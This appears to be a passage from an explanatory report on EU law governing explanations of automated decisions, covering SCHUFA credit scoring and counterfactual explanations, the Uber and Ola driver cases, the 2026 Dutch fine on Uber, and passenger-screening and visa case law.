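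The Wiesbaden judgment gives the most detailed list of what an agency must disclose. SCHUFA must identify the data it actually used for OQ, including any data on her neighbourhood, and explain why they help to predict repayment. It must rank them from most to least influential on her score and say how changes in them would have altered it. It must also explain why 85.96% counted as a high risk. It may keep its formulas, exact coefficients and comparison groups secret. IHK Saarland, the chamber of commerce, summarises the standard as an individualised account, not abstract or general information. The Hessian commissioner must now act against SCHUFA but may choose how, and the court allowed an appeal.

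### Counterfactual explanations

The Court of Justice suggested that CK could be told the extent to which "a variation in the personal data" would have changed the result. For profiling like hers, it wrote, the Vienna court could find such an explanation sufficiently transparent and intelligible. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017, although the judgment does not use the term.

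To find a counterfactual, a program looks for the smallest change to the application that would produce the desired score. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell write this as

arg min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here x is the real application, x′ an altered one, f the model and y′ the score the applicant needed. The first term measures how far the altered application's score is from y′, and d measures how much the altered application differs from the real one. The program raises the number λ step by step, increasing the penalty for missing the score, until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

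The distance d needs a common scale because €100 and one credit card are not comparable. The paper divides each change by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), the distance from the median within which half of all people lie, and adds up the results.

Suppose an agency calculates

score = 40 + monthly income / 100 − 6 × credit cards + 2 × years at the current address,

and a phone company requires 50 points. An applicant earns €1,800 a month, has three cards and moved a year ago. She gets 40 + 18 − 18 + 2 = 42 points, and the company refuses her. Any of these changes would have been enough:

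| Change | New score | MAD | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from €1,800 to €2,600 | 50 | €500 | 800 / 500 = 1.6 |
| Cards from three to one | 54 | 1 card | 2 / 1 = 2.0 |
| Years at the address from one to five | 50 | 4 years | 4 / 4 = 1.0 |

With λ = 0.01, the program adds less than a year at the address and stops at 43.75 points, because missing the target is still penalized less than moving further from the real application. With λ = 1, it reaches 49.94 points, which corresponds to almost exactly five years at the address. So the formal answer is "If you had lived at your address for five years, you would have been accepted."

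That is correct but of little use to her, since she can't change how long she has lived somewhere. Giving up two cards is a larger change by this measure, but it is the only one she could make next week. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell therefore recommend giving several counterfactuals. In *Explaining credit scores* (2025), Langenbucher and Bauer raise the question of whether an applicant would have got the phone contract with one fewer credit card. For the applicant in this example the answer is no, since she would have had 48 points, and she would want to know that before cancelling a card.

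A counterfactual about the contract also requires information from two companies. The agency knows how a cancelled card affects the score, and the phone company knows that it requires 50 points. The ruling obliges the agency to explain its score, but the applicant can't tell what would have got her the contract unless she also learns the threshold.

A counterfactual also does not list everything the model used. If the agency had also deducted points for her neighbourhood, none of the three sentences would mention it, even though that might be the factor she has the best grounds to object to. The Court requires that people can understand which of their data the system used, so a counterfactual alone seems insufficient in a case like this. Shapley values would divide the score among all the factors, but would not show what would have changed the outcome.

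### Three answers to the same customer

Suppose the applicant with 42 points asks the agency why. It could send her the formula, in this case a more typical one than the simple sum above:

> Your probability of default is P = 1 / (1 + e^−z), with z = −1.374 + 0.612·W₁ + 0.087·W₂ − 0.231·W₁W₂, where Wₖ is the weight of evidence of the interval that contains attribute k.

This fails because it is the kind of complex formula that the judges rejected, and it doesn't say what the attributes are. An engineer with the data could calculate the score from it, and a court-appointed expert might want it for that reason, but the customer could not use it to contest anything. Richard de la Tour would let a controller add the formula voluntarily if an understandable explanation came with it. The simple sum with three factors might well pass if the customer also got her own figures, because she could check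 it by hand.

The agency could also answer in general terms:

> We assess creditworthiness with a recognised statistical method that gives equal weight to socio-demographic and financial data. Our business partners decide for themselves whether to enter into a contract.

This answer is easy to read but also fails, because it would be the same for every customer and doesn't tell her which of her data the agency used or what counted against her. It resembles what Dun & Bradstreet told CK and what SCHUFA told OQ. IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making* reports a €300,000 fine for a bank that had not properly explained an automated refusal of a credit card.

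An adequate answer might read:

> We gave you 42 points, and the phone company requires 50. We used three facts about you: an income of €1,800 a month, three credit cards, and one year at your present address. The cards counted most against you, because people with several cards have missed payments more often in our records. With one card you would have had 54 points. With an income of €2,600, or after five years at your address, you would have had 50. We have the income from your application and the rest from our own files. If any of this is wrong, or if you think it gives a false picture of you, you can write to us and an employee will review the result.

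She now knows which data the agency used, how they affected the result and what would have changed it. If she has only one card, she can prove that and should get the contract. If she has three but has never used two of them, she can tell the employee. The answer would also meet most of the requirements on the Wiesbaden court's list. It does not disclose the comparison groups or the formula, although a clever reader could work out part of the formula.

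The letter complies only if it is true, because the Court requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", which in technical terms means a faithful explanation. An agency that wrote this letter but had refused her because of her neighbourhood would be breaking the law, and she would have no way of noticing.

### Models whose workings nobody can read

Both agencies invoked trade secrets, and neither argued that it did not understand its own score. SCHUFA's old scores drew on more than 250 criteria (Blasek, 2025), but SCHUFA knew the weights. The Court has not yet had to rule on a neural network or a model made of thousands of decision trees, where the controller itself needs an after-the-fact explanation.

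A program can find counterfactuals for any model by changing the input and watching the score, but they can mislead when a complex model's score doesn't rise or fall steadily with the input. For example, a model might accept an applicant at an income of €1,900, refuse her at €2,000 and accept her again from €2,600. If she earns €2,000, the statement "With €1,900 you would have been accepted" would be true, but it would mislead her about how income affects the decision.

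Ranking the factors, as the Wiesbaden court demands, is even harder. Warnecke and colleagues found that SHAP can give mostly different rankings for the same input. An agency could send a customer any of these rankings in good faith. It is an open question whether such an approximation describes the procedure "actually applied", and how much error the law tolerates. It is also unclear who would find the error, since the customer can check her data but not the model.

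SCHUFA has avoided the problem by changing its model. In April 2025 it announced a score based on twelve criteria, with published points for each, so that people can calculate their own result. The Wiesbaden judges held this against SCHUFA, because a company about to publish its new method has a weak case for keeping explanations of the old one secret. Lenders can perhaps be that open, but a fraud classifier with twelve published criteria would soon be useless because fraudsters would learn to evade it.

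According to the judgment, complexity does not release a controller from the duty to explain. On a strict reading, a company that cannot explain a model's results has to stop using the model for decisions under Article 22, a consequence Selbst and Powles had already accepted in 2017. On a more lenient reading, the company has to provide the best explanation that current methods allow. The judges did not choose between these readings.

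## Uber and Ola: drivers blocked on suspicion of fraud

Uber and Ola run ride-hailing apps and use software to look for fraud by drivers. When drivers removed for fraud asked Uber why, it said that an explanation would teach others to avoid detection. Ola also refused to explain its scores. Drivers sued both companies in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, and in 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber for blocking drivers automatically.

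### From a detour to a blocked account

Uber's detection software, ERAF, applied dozens of rules to each driver's activity, according to *Uber judgment*, an analysis of the main case by the law firm BDK Advokati. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber's systems looked for needless detours that inflate the fare and trips that a driver accepts with no intention of finishing. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports that Uber also accused some drivers of installing software to manipulate its app.

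Whether the first two signals indicate fraud depends on what the driver intended, which no software can record. Software can record that the car drove 14 kilometres on a 9-kilometre trip, but not that the passenger asked to stop at a pharmacy. A driver who often accepts trips and then cancels them may be cheating, or may work outside a station where passengers don't turn up.

A flag temporarily blocked the driver from taking trips. Two members of Uber's risk team in Kraków then reviewed the case. Under Uber's protocols, they had to consider facts other than the software's output. WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first court case, adds that Uber removed a driver only if both reviewers agreed.

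Even an accurate fraud rule can flag honest drivers. Suppose a detour rule wrongly flags one honest trip in 1,000, and a driver makes 300 trips a month. The chance of at least one false flag that month is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. If the software blocks an account only after three flagged trips in a month, the chance of a wrong block falls to about 0.4%. These figures assume that the errors are random. A driver who waits for passengers next to a closed bridge makes the same detour every day, so a rule based on repeated flags will single out that driver, even though asking about the trips would clear up the mistake.

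Uber told four drivers that it had deactivated their accounts for fraud and that the decision was final. Three of the messages gave no details, while the fourth described the behaviour. In an email of August 2020, Uber added that it might notify the police in certain circumstances. The judges later noted that such an accusation could affect a driver's taxi licence.

### Two reviewers in Kraków

Article 22 covers only decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so the case depended largely on what the two reviewers had done. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court found their involvement meaningful. The judges accepted Uber's account of the review because the drivers had not disputed it (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021). Uber still had to disclose the data behind its accusations, according to Fountain Court Chambers, a group of London barristers. In a separate case in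 April 2021, the same court ordered Uber to reinstate drivers, but this was a default judgment, so nobody had argued Uber's side.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three cases. Four drivers had challenged their removal by Uber, six wanted data and explanations from Uber, and three wanted the same from Ola. In the first case, the court found that Uber had removed three of the four drivers through solely automated decisions and had infringed Article 22.

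Uber had not explained how the reviewers influenced the outcome or what qualifications or knowledge they had, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these three drivers or let them give their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the judges also had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team had spoken to a blocked driver before deciding on permanent removal. They concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted in *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023), a press release from Worker Info Exchange, which brought the cases for the drivers. Uber said that it was disappointed and that its processes included "meaningful human review", according to TaxiPoint, a trade news site.

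Requiring two reviewers to agree before a driver is blocked adds little protection unless they judge the case independently. If each independently cleared one flagged driver in ten, together they would clear 19 in 100. But if both see only the software's flag and have learned to trust it, the second reviewer adds almost nothing. The protocol is the same in both cases, so a court needs to know what the reviewers looked at beyond the flag, how long they took and how often they overruled it. Few overruled flags would not prove that the review was empty, since the software might be good, but a company that keeps no such records will find it hard to show that its reviewers did anything.

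The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), has since drafted guidance on the subject. PPC Land (2026) reports that the March 2025 draft requires reviewers to have the authority to overrule the software and to use it when warranted. The second requirement is hard to check because someone has to decide when the software was wrong.

### The driver who had an interview

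The fourth driver, whose message described the behaviour, lost on this point. Uber stated that it had held a personal interview before the removal, and nobody disputed this. The court considered that enough to make real human involvement plausible, so it did not treat the decision as solely automated or find that Uber had wrongly refused to explain the software's logic to this driver.

That seems acceptable here because the driver knew the accusation and could answer it. But the same rule would apply if a reviewer interviewed a driver without disclosing what the software had flagged. The court read Article 15(1)(h), the right to information about the logic involved, as covering only decisions that fall under Article 22.

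In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a case note in a Dutch privacy journal, Metikoš (2023) argues that this reading is too narrow. The dispute is about the provision's reference to paragraphs 1 and 4 of Article 22, which follows the words "including profiling". The judges accepted that the Dutch text could also cover decisions in which a person took part, but thought the English and French texts could not. They argued that the reference could not concern only profiling, because paragraph 4 does not mention profiling.

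Metikoš replies that the title of Article 22 does mention profiling and covers all its paragraphs. Paragraph 4 doesn't mention solely automated decisions either, so the same argument counts equally against the court's reading. He thinks the words "at least in those cases" can refer to every kind of automated decision-making, in the English and French versions too. The Austrian supervisory authority read the provision this way in 2020, when it granted a request about a decision that was not fully automated. Metikoš still finds the court's reading understandable because the provision is badly worded.

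Fraud and security software is often the deciding factor even when an employee makes the final decision, so under the Amsterdam judges' interpretation many people would have no right to be told about its role. The judges did not ask whether the driver's interview had changed anyone's mind.

### What the companies had to disclose

For solely automated decisions, the court required the companies to disclose the factors they had considered and the weight of each "at an aggregate level". It also held that the information must be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for the decision. Both requirements come from the regulators' 2017 guidelines, and they are as hard to reconcile in the ruling as in the guidelines.

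If Ola told drivers that its fraud score depends mostly on cancelled trips, a driver who rarely cancels would still not know why their own score is high. The Court of Justice removed much of this doubt in 2025 by requiring an explanation of the individual result.

In the Ola case, the court ordered the company to disclose meaningful information about two internal ratings, a "fraud probability score" and an "earnings profile", because Ola used them in automated decisions on who got which work and at what fare. A fraud score may therefore fall under the right to explanation even if it is never used to block anyone. A driver with a high score might receive fewer trips without ever getting a message that could prompt a complaint.

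The judges reasoned similarly about Uber's pricing system, which they ordered the company to explain along with the system that matches drivers to passengers. A single fare has little effect on a driver, but Uber applies the system to every trip, and the judges treated the fares as "successive decisions" that together determine a driver's income. Worker Info Exchange, which published this part of the reasoning, is a party to the dispute, but its quotations are from the judgments.

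The court also let the drivers see their own data, including internal profiles and the tags that Uber's staff or systems had attached to them. Uber had previously given the six drivers only a general description in PDF format. WageIndicator reports that the court gave Uber one month to comply and held that a PDF is not a "structured, common, and machine-readable" format. The format matters because a driver with 3,000 trips can sort a spreadsheet by length of detour and find the suspicious trips in a minute, while finding them in a PDF could take days.

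The court rejected Ola's argument that the drivers were abusing their data rights because a trade union and Worker Info Exchange backed their requests. This may matter as much as the rest of the ruling, since a driver who has just lost an income is unlikely to sue a multinational company alone.

### Would an explanation help cheats?

Uber argued that information about its anti-fraud processes was a trade secret, and that disclosing it to drivers could help some of them get around the checks and let competitors profit from it.

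According to BDK Advokati and Metikoš, the court held that the GDPR's exception for the rights of others applies to the copy of a person's data, not to information about automated decisions. It also held that Dutch law allows a company to refuse a request for information to protect the rights and freedoms of others only if the refusal is necessary and proportionate. The court found that withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate, because Uber and Ola could have protected their secrets while giving partial information.

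The ruling is narrower than some accounts suggest. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that companies cannot use trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining an algorithmic decision. The judges held that Uber had not justified saying nothing, but they did not find that disclosure is harmless or that a company must reveal everything. It remained unclear how many more drivers would cheat if Uber explained its checks, and the published accounts of the case mention no figures from either side.

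The worry is reasonable in principle, since knowing which parts of a file mattered made evasion easier in the malware experiment described earlier. But a driver needs the evidence to contest an accusation, not the detection rule. If the company writes "On 3 March you drove 14 kilometres on a trip for which we had planned 9," the driver can answer with a photograph of a closed bridge. The sentence "We block an account after three trips in 30 days that are more than 40% too long" gives the rule, which is much more useful to a cheat because it shows how far to go without being caught.

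A driver who cheats would learn from the first sentence of the evidence that Uber compares the planned distance with the actual one, and might then make shorter detours. This probably does little harm, since most drivers can already guess that Uber makes this comparison, and shorter detours cost passengers less.

Tampering with the app is a harder case, because naming the evidence gives away the detection method. If Uber told a driver that it had detected a particular program on the driver's phone, the program's maker would learn that it needed a new version, and could test each one on an account it didn't mind losing. Uber could perhaps tell the driver only that it had found software that alters the app's location data, and show the rest to a judge. The Court of Justice later prescribed that kind of procedure for trade secrets.

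A statistical fraud score, by contrast, adds up many weak signals, so there may be no single trip to point to. The company then can't give the evidence without also revealing something about how it counts those signals. The aggregate weights that the court demanded are most useful here. A driver can learn from them which kinds of behaviour count, but a cheat who knows them still has to guess the threshold.

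### What the drivers received

Two of the drivers, one from the United Kingdom and one from Portugal, returned to court because Uber had still not given them an explanation. On 5 October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Uber had not complied. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), reports that Uber had sent the two drivers further information about the human review, which the Court of Appeal had already dismissed as symbolic. Uber had disclosed nothing meaningful about the profiling, the factors or the logic of the automated part of the decisions.

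Uber again cited security and trade secrets and argued that people had made the decisions. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber fined €584,000 for lack of transparency in automated firing*, the company said that "very specific circumstances" had led to the flags. The drivers wanted to know what those circumstances were.

The judge refused to let Uber argue again about whether the decisions had been automated. She thought the company might be holding back information because it did not want to reveal its business and revenue model. By then Uber owed the drivers €584,000 for 146 days at the court's rate of €4,000 a day, and the amount had no upper limit. She considered this proportionate because a smaller sum might not have made Uber comply.

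For at least half a year after they won, the two drivers had a judgment and a claim to a large sum of money, but Uber had not given them its reasons. The ruling established that Uber had acted unlawfully and made its silence expensive, but it had not yet helped the drivers show that they hadn't cheated. None of the three judgments of April 2023 examined whether the accusations were true, because the drivers had asked for information and human review, not for a ruling on their honesty. Winning such a case therefore didn't establish that a driver was honest, or necessarily enable the driver to prove it.

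### The fine of August 2026

The regulator's case began in 2020, when the human rights organisation Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained to the French supervisory authority, the CNIL, on behalf of 171 Uber drivers. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop procedure, the authority in the country of a company's main European establishment leads the investigation. Uber's main establishment is in the Netherlands, so the file went to the Dutch authority, the AP.

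In a decision dated 17 August 2026 and published four days later, the Dutch data protection authority (AP) fined Uber €824,990,000. The European Data Protection Board's official summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, lists breaches of Article 22 and of Article 13, which requires a company to inform people when it collects their data. The incidents took place from 2018 to 2022, and the AP says Uber has stopped the violations.

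The decision concerns drivers whom Uber's software blocked for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The fraud blocks were temporary, while the rating blocks became permanent if the ratings stayed low. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) says all of these blocks were decided with a "complete absence of human intervention". The AP did not accuse Uber of using software alone to permanently remove drivers for fraud.

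The fine goes further here than the 2023 judgment. The Court of Appeal had dealt with permanent removals, which two employees had at least nominally approved. On fraud, the AP dealt with the temporary block that comes before any review. If the fine stands, security teams that block first and check later cannot rely on the later review when the block already has serious effects.

Uber answers that the fraud blocks were usually brief. If so, some of them may fall outside Article 22. Suppose a driver earns €120 a day after fuel and pays €200 a week to rent the car. An hour's block would cost a few euros, which would be hard to call significant. A week's block would cost €840, and the driver would still owe the rent. The AP emphasises that drivers' income through Uber stopped suddenly, but it will probably have to show how long the blocks lasted.

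Uber could also rely on the contract exception, but a milder measure would often have worked. If Uber suspected a detour, it could pay the driver the planned fare, hold back the difference and ask what happened. An immediate block is easier to defend for a manipulated app, because the driver could use it to cheat on every trip.

The AP found that software alone sometimes permanently removed drivers for low ratings, while Uber says it has never automated a permanent removal. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports that Uber told a Dutch news site it "no longer" removes drivers permanently by automated systems alone. This wording suggests that it once did, but it may be the journalist's rather than Uber's.

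Uber calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and says it removed 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. Dividing the fine by 126, which gives about €6.5 million per driver, is misleading because the number covers only one year of the period and leaves out everyone Uber blocked temporarily, including all the drivers it suspected of fraud. The AP has not published the total number of drivers affected, so outsiders will find it difficult to judge the fine against the harm done. The AP based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover, about €44.5 billion in 2025. The fine is about 1.9% of that, a little under half of the 4% maximum.

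Less is public about the breach of Article 13. Uber's privacy notice, at least in the period that the Court of Appeal examined, told drivers that Uber used automated decisions, for example to deactivate users who had committed fraud. The AP still found that Uber had not sufficiently informed drivers about automated decision-making, so it evidently considered this general statement inadequate.

Uber has appealed, and no court had issued a final ruling by October 2026, so the amount could still fall. Uber is also contesting two earlier Dutch fines that grew out of the same French complaints, €10 million for poor information for drivers and €290 million for data transfers to the United States. According to PPC Land, companies had overturned or were challenging close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by May 2026.

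The investigation has probably helped Uber's current drivers more than the Amsterdam lawsuits have, because Uber has stopped the practices that the AP objected to. The 171 drivers who complained get no money from the fine, which goes to the state. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped French drivers request their data, is preparing a collective claim for compensation, for which the drivers will have to show which blocks made them lose work, and for how long.

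## Air passenger screening: opaque systems before the Court of Justice

Uber's drivers could use the GDPR because a company had blocked them, but the GDPR does not apply to police authorities when they process personal data to prevent or investigate crime. Air passengers whom police software selects for closer examination therefore mostly can't use it. The directive on data protection in criminal matters covers that police work, and the more specific Passenger Name Record Directive of 2016 covers airline bookings.

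In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice decided which of these laws applies to passenger data. The GDPR applies to the airline that collects booking data and sends them to the police. It does not apply to the police unit that searches the data for suspects, unless the search also serves border control. A passenger can therefore use Article 15 to ask the airline what it holds about her, but not to ask the police unit why its software picked her. Article 22 doesn't protect her against the unit's decisions either.

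### How the screening works

The directive lists 19 categories of booking data, including the passenger's name, itinerary, contact details, payment, baggage and travelling companions. Airlines send these data to a national Passenger Information Unit for everyone who flies into or out of the EU, whether or not the passenger is under suspicion. Member states may include flights within the EU if a threat justifies it. Before the plane lands or leaves, the unit's software checks each record against databases and preset criteria.

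The Court allows only databases of people or objects that the authorities are looking for or have placed under alert. The preset criteria, which the directive calls "pre-determined", are profiles for finding people whom the police don't yet know. A Verfassungsblog (2023) post quotes the European Commission as explaining that the criteria come from past and current investigations and pick out passengers who fit "certain abstract profiles".

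Suppose a unit is looking for drug couriers. Its profile gives one point each for a one-way ticket, payment in cash, a purchase within 24 hours of departure and travel without checked baggage. It subtracts a point for frequent flyers, because the Court requires criteria to take exonerating circumstances into account as well, and it reports a match at four points. A man flying to his father's funeral would match if he met all four criteria and was not a frequent flyer.

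An officer at the unit then has to review the match. She sees that two people with the same surname booked the same flight that evening, and closes the match. The unit may pass a match on to the police or customs only if the review leaves a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime. Those authorities may not make a decision that significantly affects the passenger based on the software's output alone. This rule resembles Article 22 of the GDPR but comes from the passenger directive.

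### Five wrong matches in six

The judges cited European Commission figures for 2018 and 2019 showing that at least five in six of the people the software matched turned out on individual review to be wrong matches.

The judges attributed the errors to unverified data and preset criteria. A record includes a date of birth only if the airline has collected one, so a search for a wanted man can return other people with the same name. The criteria describe behaviour that honest travellers share with criminals, as the funeral example shows.

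Criminals are rare among passengers, so even a tiny error rate can make most matches wrong, as with security alerts. If the police had good reason to stop 100 in a million passengers, and the software found 90 of them but also wrongly matched one in 2,200 of the others, five in six matches would be wrong.

Many security teams would be glad if one alert in six were real, but a false alert takes an analyst only a few minutes to deal with. A false match means that an officer has gone through an innocent person's payments, travel plans and companions, and that person will probably never find out. The remaining sixth were not all criminals, only people whom the officers did not clear at this stage. The figure also combines database matches with criteria matches, so it doesn't show how well the criteria work on their own.

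The Court still considered the screening suitable for fighting terrorism and serious crime, because the system had already identified some dangerous passengers. But it held that the screening's suitability "essentially depends" on the human review working properly.

### Why the Court ruled out self-learning systems

The case began when the Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian organisation, challenged Belgium's law on passenger data. (The complaint about Uber came from a French organisation with nearly the same name.) Belgium's Constitutional Court asked the Court of Justice whether the directive was compatible with the rights to privacy and data protection. The judges upheld the directive, but only by interpreting it narrowly. In *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court* (2022), the digital rights network EDRi regretted that they had upheld it.

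On that interpretation, the units may not use self-learning systems for the preset criteria. The judges meant artificial intelligence that can modify the assessment process, in particular the criteria and their weights, "without human intervention or review".

Part of their argument is about wording, since criteria that a program can rewrite by itself are not pre-determined. They also argued that, given how AI works, it might be impossible to understand why a program had produced a match. The officer's review could then become pointless, and the passenger could lose the right to an effective remedy guaranteed by Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, meaning a real chance to challenge the decision in court.

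The officer and the passenger both need to know the reason for a match, but for different purposes. With the courier profile, the officer knows that four facts produced the match and can look for an innocent explanation for them. If the software reports only a score of 0.93, she doesn't know what to look for. The passenger needs the reason later, if the police act on the match and he wants to sue.

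The judges were particularly concerned about discrimination. The directive forbids criteria based on characteristics such as race, religion, political opinions or health, and the Court held that this also covers neutral criteria that disadvantage people with those characteristics. For example, a rule that adds a point for ordering a special meal does not mention religion but could single out Muslim and Jewish passengers. A lawyer who can read the profile will notice this, but one who sees only the score may not.

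The wording argument and the opacity argument do not always exclude the same systems. A points table that adjusts its own points every night is easy to read, but the ban as worded covers it because the points are not preset. The ban as worded does not cover a neural network that engineers trained once and then froze, even though the network may be unreadable and the worry about opacity applies to it.

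The legal commentary *A Directive altered beyond recognition* describes the passage as meant to limit the use of self-learning algorithms in developing criteria. Such a limit could affect a unit that lets a program propose new criteria for an officer to approve. The officer's approval would be a meaningful check on a profile with five rules, but it would mean very little for a network with 100,000 weights.

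The judges wrote only that understanding a match "might be impossible", relying on their Advocate General's opinion rather than on evidence about a particular system. An engineer could apply an after-the-fact explanation method such as SHAP to the frozen network, but SHAP's rankings are unstable and would be a weak basis for an officer's suspicion or a judge's ruling.

### What a passenger may learn

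Before any lawsuit, the authorities must make sure the person can understand how the criteria and programs work, well enough to decide whether to go to court. They don't have to reveal the criteria at this point. They might tell the funeral traveller that the unit looks for drug couriers by examining how people book and pack, and that an officer checks every match. This explains the system, and a courier would learn little from it.

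If the passenger sues, the court and, in principle, the passenger himself must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence for the decision, including the preset criteria and how the programs work. A refused borrower has no such right under the GDPR, where a regulator or court decides how much of a lender's trade secrets she may see.

The judges make an exception when State security is threatened, requiring access for the court but not for the passenger. Since the screening is partly meant to find terrorists, governments will probably invoke this exception in many of the most important cases.

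### ZZ and the essence of the grounds

The Court had already dealt with secret security reasons in 2013, in the case of ZZ, a French citizen. He had lived in the United Kingdom for ten years with his British wife and children when the authorities refused to let him back in after a trip abroad. According to Open Society Justice Initiative's *Case Watch*, they accused him of involvement in an Algerian armed group but never prosecuted him. A special immigration tribunal held secret hearings without him or his lawyers and dismissed his appeal.

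According to the Court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-300/11* (2013), a state may withhold a ground as far as State security strictly requires, but must tell the person the essence of the reasons. When the case returned to London, the Court of Appeal confirmed that this minimum has no exception. WLR Daily's summary, *ZZ (France) v Secretary of State for the Home Department (No 2)* (2014), reports that the need to protect evidence may affect how officials inform the person, but cannot justify withholding the essence. Officials could keep an informer's name from ZZ, for instance, but not the substance of their allegations against him.

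The officials in ZZ's case kept their reason secret, but a judge could read it and the government could summarise it. If an opaque program produces a match, there may be no reason on file, and so nothing for a government to summarise. This is probably the best argument for the 2022 ban, although the judges did not put it in those terms.

### R.N.N.S. and the objection from another state

R.N.N.S., an Egyptian, applied in June 2017 for a visa to visit his future parents-in-law in the Netherlands. The Dutch foreign minister refused it twelve days later on a standard form with eleven boxes. The minister ticked the box for applicants whom one or more member states considered a threat to public policy, internal security, public health or international relations. R.N.N.S. didn't learn which of the four applied or which state had objected.

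During the court case, the minister revealed that Hungary had objected. R.N.N.S. then asked Hungarian diplomats in several countries for the reason but learned nothing. The same box was ticked for K.A., a Syrian woman who wanted to visit her children in the Netherlands, because Germany had objected.

In *Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2020), which decided both cases, the Court of Justice held that the refusing state must name the objecting state and the specific ground for refusal and, where appropriate, give the essence of the reasons. It must also say which authority the applicant can contact about remedies in the objecting state. Dutch judges can check that the objection concerned this applicant and not, for example, someone with the same name, but only the courts of the objecting state can examine whether it was justified. Frasca criticises this limit for making the right to a remedy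 more complicated. For example, a man in Egypt who wants to visit his in-laws in the Netherlands would have to sue in Hungary to challenge a Hungarian objection.

An older case more closely resembles a software match. *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law*, a speech by a judge of the Court, describes how Spain refused entry or visas to two Algerians married to Spanish citizens. It did so solely because a shared border database contained German alerts about them, and the alerts included no reasons. In 2006 the Court held that Spain could not refuse them automatically. Spain first had to verify that each was a genuine and sufficiently serious threat, using information that Germany had to supply.

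Visa offices also use classifiers. A later Verfassungsblog post (2023) reports that the Dutch data protection authority questioned whether the foreign ministry's profiling of visa applicants was proportionate and free of discrimination. The post links this to the Court's warning that self-learning risk models can deprive people of judicial protection.

### Reasons as part of the right to a court

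These rulings rest on laws other than Article 22 of the GDPR. The Court interpreted the passenger directive in the judgment on passenger records and the EU's Visa Code in R.N.N.S. ZZ and the Spanish case concern the free movement of EU citizens and their families. The Court also relied on Article 47 of the Charter in ZZ, R.N.N.S. and the passenger case.

The reasoning is clearest in R.N.N.S. People must be able to learn the reasons for a decision so that they can defend themselves and decide "whether there is any point in applying to the court". The court also needs those reasons to review the decision. In 2022 the Court of Justice cited this passage when it required authorities to explain how the screening works, and it cited ZZ when it required access to the grounds and evidence.

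In state security, the duty to give reasons comes from the right to a court under Article 47 of the Charter, and it applies whether a machine or a person made the decision. Acting on an officer's hunch requires reasons just as much as acting on a score does. Under the GDPR, by contrast, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal denied one Uber driver an explanation of the software's logic because an employee had interviewed him.

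The right is also weaker than the GDPR's right of access, which anyone can use without a dispute. Article 47 helps only people who claim that someone has violated a right guaranteed by EU law, and they have to know about the violation. The five in six whom an officer clears realistically have nothing to take to court, and a passenger whom customs officers question for an hour because of a match might struggle to show that anyone made a decision against her.

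### Since 2022

In March 2025, almost three years after the passenger judgment, the European Data Protection Board published guidance on applying it, *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025). The statement repeats the duties to inform passengers and courts, recommends that authorities adopt clear rules for balancing these duties against secrecy, and urges national legislatures to amend their laws as soon as possible.

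Meanwhile, the Court of Justice has extended the rule from ZZ in a series of Hungarian cases, which *Bukla (C-26/25)* (Matevžič, 2026) describes. Matevžič works for the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, the human rights organisation behind much of this litigation. In Hungary, the security agencies' opinions bound the immigration authority, although neither the authority nor the foreigner knew the classified reasons. The Hungarian courts considered it sufficient that the judges could see the files.

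In GM (2022), an asylum case, the Court of Justice held that a judge's access to the file cannot make up for the applicant's inability to respond to it, and that unreasoned opinions from security agencies cannot bind the asylum authority. Hungarian courts then ordered the agencies to disclose the essence of their grounds to several applicants. In several cases the agencies instead issued a new opinion that the person was no longer a risk. In others they disclosed a single sentence naming an article of the criminal code.

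In NW and PQ (2024), the Court applied the same minimum to foreigners who may have a right of residence through an EU citizen in the family. Hungary's Supreme Court responded in 2025 with a new procedure, in which a public prosecutor reads the classified file and tells the judge whether the person is a threat, but the person still learns nothing. The Court of Justice has since ruled again in Bukla, and Matevžič presents that judgment as further strengthening the right to know.

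## Five security classifiers tested against the GDPR

Borrowers and drivers asked for explanations of automated decisions about themselves, but papers on security software often cite the same right to explanation as a legal reason for tools to explain their alerts to analysts. Oriaro and Mishra (2025) write in *Improving cybersecurity through explainable artificial intelligence* that Article 22 contains a right to explanation, and that businesses must therefore "explain when their security systems have made automated decisions". They add that methods such as SHAP and LIME help businesses comply. Nadeem and colleagues write that the right to explanation in the "GDPR AI act" makes it "tricky to deploy black-box models".

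The GDPR and the AI Act are separate laws, and the AI Act was still a draft when the survey appeared. The AI Act's own right to an explanation will have little practical reach before December 2027, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

The first quotation is closer to the law, but Article 22 does not mention an explanation. The duty to explain comes from Article 15(1)(h), as the Court of Justice interpreted it in 2025. It covers decisions that are solely automated and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An alert about a server is rarely such a decision. Where the duty applies, the explanation is owed to the person concerned, so a SHAP chart on an analyst's screen doesn't fulfil it.

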